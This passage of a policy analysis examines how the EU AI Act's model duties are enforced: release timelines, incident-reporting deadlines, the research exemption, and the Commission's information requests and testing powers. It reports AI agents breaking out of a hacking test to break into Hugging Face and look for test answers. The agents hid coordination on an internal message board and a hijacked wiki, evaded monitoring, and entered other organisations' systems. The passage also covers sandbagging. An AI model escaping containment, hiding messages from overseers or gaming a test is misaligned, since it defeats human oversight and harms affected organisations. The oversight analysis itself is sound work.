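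In the earlier example of the 400-billion-parameter model, the provider notifies the Commission on 15 March and must confirm its safety framework by 12 April. The AI Office receives the framework about a week later, and training finishes around 24 July. If the company releases the model on 1 October, the Model Report is due that day, or around 22 October with the extension. On the release date, the AI Office has known the estimated compute for six and a half months and has had the framework for more than five, but it may not have seen any results from tests of the finished model. The company can share results earlier in its informal talks with the AI Office, but the Code does not require it to.

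The timing for updates is similar. If a signatory changes a released model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. But it then has five business days to send the updated report to the AI Office, so the Office may read about the change after people have started using it.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

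A provider that has signed the Code may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. For each risk, it normally defines tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

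Two companies could both follow the Code and still treat models with identical abilities differently. One might set a cyber tier at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. It could then release a model with ordinary safeguards if tests showed the model was comfortably below that point. The other might set its tier lower, at finding unknown flaws in common software, and hold back its model until it had better protection.

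The AI Office receives a detailed justification in the Model Report, but it does not approve the criteria or the result. The report must also state how the company made the decision and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office finds the reasoning weak, it can ask for more information or use its stronger powers, though the model will usually be on the market by then.

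One practical argument for leaving the judgement with the provider is that it knows its model far better than the AI Office's 38 safety staff can. Another is that there is no agreed measure of how much risk is too much. But this lets a provider that gains from an early release set its own standard for releasing, and change it later if it explains why.

The Code tries to contain this conflict of interest within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Typically, the executives who run research and product development own the risks from their work. Another executive, who runs neither area, monitors how they manage those risks, a board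 committee oversees the whole process, and auditors check that it works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules make it harder for one product manager to push through a release, but a board that wants to release the model can still do so.

### What signing the Code changes

Of the developers named earlier, only Meta has not signed the Code's safety and security chapter. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has indicated in its guidelines that it will focus on whether they follow it. Signing does not prove that a company complies, however, and only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of conformity.

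Under Article 55(2), a company that relies on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and model access, because the Commission will know less about how the company works.

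The Code's deadlines do not bind companies that have not signed it, such as Meta. Meta does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report on the day it releases a model, and its only deadline for reporting a serious incident is "without undue delay". If Meta took three weeks to report an incident that signatories report in five days, the Commission could still use the Code as a benchmark and ask why.

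### When an incident is serious enough to report

The Code sets four deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the signatory is doing about it. An analysis of the causes can come later.

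act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025, points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies a reason to report when in doubt. Even so, it is hard to tell where the duty starts. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident for AI systems, but Chapter V has no definition of its own for models.

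Two other incidents at OpenAI show the difficulty. In one, its agents (models that can carry out computer tasks on their own) took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring. They made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The incident suggests that OpenAI had lost track of what its agents were doing, but it is not obvious that any of the Code's four deadlines applies to a case like this.

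In the other incident, agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Independent security researchers made this public in September and claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the claim and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

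Press accounts of the wiki case conflict. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are not just a box to tick, so one of them may have misread it. The date of any report matters more than whether one exists, because OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly.

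Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly and reporting only its worst cases. That would be a defensible reading of the text, but it would leave the AI Office without reports of smaller failures that might have warned it of a larger one. The reporting period also starts only when the company notices an incident, so no deadline helps if it fails to notice. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what was happening on the wiki.

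### The legal texts on unreleased models

Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" from the Act if it happens before a model is on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models at this stage from the definition of a general-purpose model, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On a narrow reading of these provisions, a company that trains a highly dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory has almost no obligations under Chapter V.

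Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be before training starts. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and recital 115 mentions serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. The Commission's guidelines apply the duties to manage risk and protect the model throughout its lifecycle, starting with the pre-training run.

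A supporter of the narrow reading can answer most of this. The duty to evaluate before release might concern only models that a company does release, just as a carmaker that must test the brakes before selling a car does not break the law by skipping the test on a prototype it never sells. The reference to incidents during development is harder to explain, because a company must report an incident without undue delay and cannot wait months until it decides to sell the model. But that reference is in a recital, and the Court of Justice does not allow recitals to override the articles.

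Recital 97, which contains the exemption for purely internal processes mentioned earlier, goes on to state that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. That statement would have no purpose if the exemption also covered these models. But the recital then excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

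These sentences fit together most naturally if the exclusion depends on how the company uses the model. If the company is only studying and testing the model, the exclusion applies. If its engineers use the model every day to write software, or its managers use it to run the business, research is no longer the sole purpose, and a systemic-risk model should be subject to the duties even if no customer ever uses it. But Article 3(63) does not contain the word "sole", and a company would probably rely on that omission.

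| Situation | If duties start at release | If duties run through the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| The company is training a model that it plans to sell in the EU | Notification only | Notification and all four duties in Article 55 |
| Engineers use an unreleased model for their daily work | Probably no duties, apart from any notification | All four duties, on the strength of recital 97 |
| An unreleased model runs an essential part of a service for EU customers | Probably all four duties, because the use is not purely internal | All four duties |
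| The company tests a new version built on the pre-training run of a released model | Arguably none until the new version is released | All four duties, because it is still the same model |
| The company tests a model that is already on the EU market | All four duties | All four duties |

The Code applies during development. A signatory promises to assess risks before release and not to continue developing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The Code also requires protection against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves outside the company's systems or sabotage its work. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so if the Act does not apply to a model, the Commission cannot fine a signatory for breaking its promises about that model.

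### The arguments since July 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic made this a practical dispute. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters takes the narrow view. He argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the duty to report incidents applies only once a model is on the market. He considers the resulting gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. He notes that aviation has dealt with the same problem by having independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. He wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism, how providers should report incidents that occur before release.

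Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent enters the real world. Article 2(8) gives this some support, because it does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That sounds like a planned trial, such as letting a few hospitals try out a diagnostic tool, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face.

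The Commission has defended a wide reading of the Act. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic were doing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report based on Euronews, a Commission representative also argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

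Neither ground fits the text well. A company does not place a model on the market by testing it, because testing does not supply the model to anyone. The definition of placing on the market also does not include an effect on the EU market, which is part of the definition of systemic risk. The Commission's position is stronger for a model that a company already uses to run a service it sells. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers believe the research exemption covers testing.

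Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, he would update the Act, because he thinks the risk arises once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it. His argument for changing the law is persuasive, but it also implies that the present law may not be enough.

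### How the Hugging Face intrusion fits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this, to learn the limits of their abilities. According to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*, the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model not yet released.

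According to Hardwareluxx, the attack began on 9 July. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions. OpenAI's staff gave more details at a security conference in August. Küsters reports that several copies of the models had used OpenAI's internal package manager as a message board to share ways of breaking out. OpenAI found the board and removed it, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's system for monitoring the models for such behaviour apparently detected none of this.

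If only the unreleased model had been involved, the narrow reading would put the episode outside Chapter V. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, pointed out. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends at release, so it doesn't cover tests on a model that customers can already use. The duties already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI's position, according to The Next Web, is that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. That may not help OpenAI much, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, if it applies to models by analogy, includes harm that a malfunction causes indirectly.

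If the unreleased model came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, the Commission's guidelines would treat both as one model, and OpenAI could not call it unreleased. If it came from a new run, it would be a new model, and the Commission would have to rely on its weaker arguments about internal use and effects on the market.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The role of GPT-5.6 Sol supports at least the first part of that conclusion. Article 55 would be much harder to apply if a single new model carried out the same attack a month before its release.

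### What OpenAI told the Commission, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 23 July, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. In Swissinfo's account, he gave no date, named no article of the Act and declined to describe the exchange. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had just disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

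Euractiv describes OpenAI's notification as a report to the AI Office under the Act and contrasts it with the RubyGems case, where no formal report arrived. This suggests that OpenAI reported under Article 55(1)(c), which covers serious incidents, although neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have named that provision publicly.

However, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament as rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports both remarks.

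Both accounts can be true. The officials must have meant that OpenAI contacted them before it announced its own role on 21 July, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on the 16th. OpenAI notified the Commission in confidence, and nothing in Article 55 requires the Commission to pass such a report to Parliament. Benifei and his colleagues would then have learned of OpenAI's role from its blog post. If he meant that the Commission also learned of it that way, the accounts conflict, and the Commission's is better supported, though only by two consistent public statements of its own. Neither statement gives a date, so OpenAI might have notified the Commission several days before the blog post or only an hour before.

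OpenAI probably met the Code's five-day deadline if it learned of its models' role on or after 16 July and notified the Commission before its 21 July announcement. Benifei's wider complaint holds whether or not OpenAI met the deadline. The AI Office found out because OpenAI chose to tell it, while lawyers disagreed about whether the company had to.

The notification does not settle that disagreement, because a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law requires it. Both companies later gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin relayed this report but could not verify it. If either company refuses to answer because it believes the Act does not cover testing, the Court of Justice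 may have to decide whether it does.

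## Opening an inquiry and requesting documents

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents if it needs the information to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not need a complaint, an incident or proof of a breach. It first used this power in the last week of August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 companies.

### What can start an inquiry

Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the Code. Much of its information comes from the providers' own notices, Model Reports and incident reports. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would also follow market developments and concerns raised by national regulators and citizens. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, admitted in November that the Office had learned of some incidents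 from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can prompt an inquiry by sending a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then choose to use its powers to look into the matter, after informing the AI Board.

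In the earlier example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best models, but the Commission expects no notice for it. If panel members noticed the model's abilities, they could alert the AI Office, and the Commission could ask for the provider's own test results before deciding whether to designate the model. The panel cannot send a binding request itself, but it can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, as long as it substantiates the need.

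Article 89(2) gives companies that build products on someone else's model the right to complain about the provider. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company thinks the provider broke them. For example, a firm that makes software for hospitals might complain that the provider won't give it the documentation on the model's limits that Article 53 requires. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq points out that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. However, Article 89 does not oblige the Office to open one. Companies may also hesitate to complain because they depend on the provider for the model in their product.

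The Commission announced this channel and two others when enforcement began. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares them.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | The company sends a reasoned complaint to the Commission |
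| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as engineers and contractors | Models, and the AI products that the AI Office supervises | Anonymous, with a secure inbox for follow-up questions |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Those AI products only, not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | The sender must give a name and contact details; the Office may pass the complaint to a national authority |

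The tool for the general public therefore excludes the duties this report is about. A novelist who suspects that a provider trained its model on her books has no formal channel, and neither does a company whose servers a model has attacked, unless the company also builds on that model. Either can write to the AI Office, which may follow up as part of its own monitoring, but only downstream companies have the right to complain under Article 89. The whistleblower tool is probably the most valuable of the three for safety, because the people who know that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning usually work there.

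### Dialogue before a formal request

The AI Office prefers to start with the technical compliance dialogues it has held since 2025. Article 91(2) separately allows a structured dialogue before a request for information, but the Commission can skip this step. The Act does not specify how a structured dialogue should run or whether the existing talks count as one.

A provider that says nothing in an informal dialogue risks no fine. Accounts of how well these talks worked before August 2026 differ. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the Office's approach very cooperative. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act obliges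 them to publish (reported in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Both accounts can be right, since talks can be friendly without producing any documents.

In August Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, suggesting that dialogue could spare a provider a formal request (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By November she was describing the same requests as having gone to all the main AI companies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Cooperation may still earn goodwill, but a provider would be unwise to count on it to prevent a formal request.

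### What the Commission can demand, and who answers

The European Commission's *Article 91* page lists two kinds of material that the Commission can request: the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation, test results and records of serious incidents, and "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission can therefore ask questions that no existing document answers, such as how many employees can copy a model's weights, and the provider has to write a reply. The Commission would find it much harder to justify a question about the company's pricing plans.

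Article 91 lets the Commission request information only from the model's provider, not from the cloud company that hosts the model, the outside experts who tested it or the victim of an attack. In competition cases, it can send requests to any company, including customers and rivals of the one under investigation. When it investigates a model, it has to rely on the provider's account or on what others volunteer.

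Every request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- the information required
- the period for supplying it
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Act sets no minimum period for a reply. The Implementing Regulation does not appear to set one either, since it deals with model evaluations and proceedings for fines, according to the Future of Life Institute. The request's statement of purpose allows the provider to judge whether a question is necessary. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request for information sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement in a competition case because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely.

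The provider or its representative must supply the requested information. Providers based outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative in the EU. For a company, the duty falls on the people authorised to represent it by law or by its statutes, typically its directors.

Lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains "fully responsible" if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If an outside law firm leaves a failed safety test out of the reply, the Commission can fine the provider, even if the provider has a claim against the firm.

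### Whether a provider may decline

A provider may not decline a request under Article 91, which states that the provider "shall supply" the information. Article 101(1)(b) allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes refusal as "finable on its own", meaning that the Commission does not have to prove any other breach.

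The doubt comes from the title of the first letters, which according to Mätzler was "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, that term means a request the recipient may leave unanswered. The law firm Orrick (2024) was already pointing AI companies to antitrust practice as a guide to the Commission's new powers, so the companies' lawyers may well read the title that way.

When the Commission investigates a suspected cartel under Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on competition, it can request information by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it must not mislead the Commission. If the Commission needs the answer, it adopts a formal decision, and the company can then be fined for not responding.

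| | Simple request in a competition case | Request by decision in a competition case | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to reply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine it for silence? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fine an incorrect or misleading reply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fine an incomplete reply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the company challenge the request in court? | No | Yes | Unclear |

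Article 91 provides for only one kind of request about models. It has the same consequences as a request by decision, so the recipient must reply whatever the Commission calls it. The AI Act's rules on products provide for both simple requests and requests by decision, and Mondaq notes that a company need not answer a simple request about a product.

If the Commission immediately fined a provider for ignoring the first letter, the provider could argue that Article 91(4) requires a warning about fines for bad information but not about fines for not replying, whereas Article 92 requires a request for access to a model to mention the fines for refusing. It could also argue that it reasonably read "simple request" in its usual EU sense, so its failure to reply was neither intentional nor negligent. I doubt that second argument would work for a company with experienced EU counsel, but it is not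 hopeless.

Euractiv's account suggests that the Commission will avoid this dispute. If a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the provider risks a fine for not replying only after that second request. Article 91 does not require a second request, so a provider cannot insist on one.

It is unclear how a provider can challenge an excessive question. In competition cases, a company can immediately go to court over a request the Commission makes by formal decision. Article 91 never calls the request a decision, so a provider might have to refuse to answer, wait for a fine and challenge the fine. One limit from competition law probably applies here too. Under the Court of Justice's 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement, although the company must still hand over facts and existing documents.

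### How a reply goes wrong

A provider that does reply can still break the rules, and the maximum fine is the same as for breaching the model duties themselves. There are several ways to get it wrong:

- An incomplete reply leaves out something the Commission asked for. A provider might send twelve reports on its model's hacking abilities and miss a thirteenth, by a team in another country. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a poor internal search is a risky excuse.
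- A late reply arrives after the period set in the request. Article 101 does not mention lateness, but the period is part of the request, and a provider that misses it has not complied. It should ask for an extension before the period runs out.
- A misleading reply may contain only true statements. "Outside evaluators found no serious problem" is misleading if the evaluators had two days with a weaker version of the model.
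- An over-redacted reply hides what the Commission needs to see. Articles 53 and 55 already require the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, so secrecy alone does not justify blacking out a passage. The provider can mark it as confidential and send it.

The Commission does pursue companies under other laws for failing to comply with information requests. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission has taken the preliminary view that the online retailer Temu failed to comply with several requests about its EU operations, IT systems and business records, and so may have obstructed an investigation.

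### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent the first letters between Monday 24 August and Wednesday 26 August. Euractiv reported the requests on the Wednesday, and Virkkunen told it that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler's date of 24 August fits her statement, but Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post in which Virkkunen discussed the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which may be where Mondaq's date comes from.

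In its letters, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Virkkunen said the main concern was to stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Recital 114 of the Act accepts either internal or independent external testing, so Meta could answer that it uses no outside evaluators without admitting a breach of the Act. The Code has a firmer requirement for external testing. Virkkunen later overstated the Act by saying that it obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts.

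On copyright, the Commission asked companies how they comply with EU law and what data they used for training. Euractiv, citing Virkkunen, reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had either not published the required summary of training data or not answered its informal questions on copyright. Mondaq describes the recipients more narrowly, as companies that had done neither, but Virkkunen's own account is the better guide.

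Sources differ on what the figure of more than 30 companies covers. Euractiv and Mondaq apply it to the copyright questions alone. A Commission spokesman used it for all the requests, on safety as well as training data, and said the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission repeated that total on 1 September. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The accounts largely agree if most letters dealt with copyright and a smaller number also covered the systemic-risk duties. The Commission has not said how many letters covered those duties.

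Writing to 30 companies was a broader start than some campaigners wanted. Touzet of SaferAI had told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The broader approach uses staff time that could go to those few, but it also makes it hard for a small developer to assume that nobody is checking.

### The replies, and the questions of November 2026

In early October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to describe the replies' contents (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). On 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered and the analysis was continuing. The Commission has therefore not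 had to decide whether to fine anyone for ignoring a "simple" request.

The order of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. On 14 October Euronews reported that both had received requests about the summer's incidents. But in her statement that day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen mentioned security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. In November she presented questions about the incidents as a new step, taken on Friday 6 November. The most likely explanation is that both companies received the general questions in August and the specific ones in November, although Euronews may have known of a separate request in between.

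In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 31 July a Commission official had told reporters that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" on the incidents. If the November questions were the first to deal with the incidents directly, the follow-up took 14 weeks. None of the reports names the article the Commission used to ask these questions, so it is uncertain whether refusing to answer could lead to a fine.

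Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO). A request for information can't solve that problem, because even an honest and full reply leaves out whatever the provider never noticed.

She also said that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow. Reports up to early December mention no formal investigation, finding of a breach or fine arising from the letters. In an open letter to EU leaders (summarised by Uuk), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations, including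 claims about compute and test results.

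## Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself instead of relying on the provider's account of it. The Commission can require the provider to give it access to the model's interface, weights and source code, the servers the model runs on, and anything else the company's employees can reach. By the end of November 2026, nothing public suggested that the Commission had used this power. EU bodies got access to some of the year's strongest models, but only through voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

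### Two grounds for a test

The AI Office may test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". This ground covers every general-purpose model, including those trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A provider might answer every question about its filter against malware requests without the AI Office learning how often the filter fails. But the wording implies that the Commission has already asked for information, so a provider that had never received a request could object to such a test. The letters of August 2026 may have removed that objection for the companies that received them.

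The AI Office may also test a systemic-risk model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, this ground does not depend on Article 91. Suppose researchers publish a method that gets the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to plan attacks on power grids. The AI Office could test the model without first questioning the provider, even if the provider had followed every rule.

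The Act allows the Office to test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. A press report, a whistleblower or the Office's own reading of a Model Report could therefore also prompt a test. Christoph describes this ground more narrowly, as available when the panel has issued an alert.

When Virkkunen says that requests for information always come first, she is therefore describing the Commission's practice. The Act does not require it for systemic risks. Asking first makes sense because a provider's documents show the testers what the provider has already tried. But if a model on the market seems dangerous, the weeks this takes may be better spent testing it.

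### The Board and the structured dialogue

On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, whose opinion does not bind it. Article 92 does not say that the consultation must take place at a meeting, so a written one would presumably be enough. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, so waiting for a meeting could delay an urgent test by more than three months.

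The structured dialogue before a request for access is optional. It can save the testers from repeating the provider's work, and they may conclude from it that a test is unnecessary. However, it also gives the provider advance notice of a test, and a company can tighten its filters in days.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission requests access by a formal decision. Under Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. Article 92 also requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for failing to provide access. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much the model processes in a given time).

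| Kind of access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API) | Send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer's software does |
| Model weights | Run the model on other hardware, train it further, and examine its internal calculations |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model works, including its filters |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the provider protects the servers that run the model |
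| System state during use | Inspect and change what the model is working with in the middle of a task |
| Everything that employees can reach | Use internal tools and, if the company keeps them, versions of the model without safeguards |

The AI Office's access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". For example, testing whether a chatbot manipulates its users would hardly justify a demand to inspect a data centre.

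AI Office staff could test a model on general sale through an ordinary customer account, but the provider's filters would block many of the prompts they most need to try, and the company might close the account. An interface may also be too limited for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, warned that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that testers could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

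The provider must ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Likely examples are a cap on prompts per hour and a filter that refuses every question about hacking. "Other constraints" could also cover contract terms, such as a clause forbidding users from probing the model for weaknesses.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the prompts would learn what the AI Office suspects and could adjust the model to them before the test ended.

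Switching off the logs makes it harder for a provider to notice when its model is misbehaving. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills, and the company's monitoring apparently missed it. If the AI Office ran a similar test with the provider's logging off, containing the model would depend on the Office's own monitoring. The words "to the extent necessary" allow a compromise, such as keeping alarms for unexpected network traffic while hiding the prompts.

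When the Commission published a draft in March 2026, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that "all levels of access granted to employees" would set a different standard for every provider, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It wanted access limited to what was "necessary and proportionate". The Commission kept employee-level access in the final text, where the limit, "appropriate", is looser than the one the association asked for.

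The association also complained that a provider could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply, and the final rules on evaluations contain no procedure for doing so. Because the demand is a formal decision, the provider can probably ask the EU courts to annul it, but the time limit would keep running unless a judge suspended it.

Article 92 does not let the Commission enter a building or seize a server. If a company in California refuses access, the Commission can fine it. Article 101 caps that fine at 3% of turnover, the same as for other breaches, rather than the 1% Christoph gives. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. Article 92 does not mention interviews, so when investigating a model the Commission would have to arrange them in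 a structured dialogue or put its questions in writing.

### Who does the testing

The AI Office can test the model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to test it on the Commission's behalf. Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation gives the Commission three ways to find these experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep the successful candidates on a list for later cases. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also hire experts through a procurement procedure, such as a tender.

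Experts must be independent of every provider of AI models or systems. To judge this, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether, in at least the previous 12 months, the expert has had a contract with the provider whose model is being tested or with any other provider. It also considers earlier appointments to test models for the Commission, though the regulation does not specify whether these count for or against an expert.

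The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically excludes anyone. An engineer who left Anthropic ten months ago, for example, could test an OpenAI model if the Commission was satisfied that she was independent.

Uuk compares this with the practice of other EU bodies that judge product safety. The European Medicines Agency does not accept experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their investments, jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations. Uuk wanted the rules to also cover support that AI companies give researchers without an ordinary contract, such as free computing power or a seat on an advisory board.

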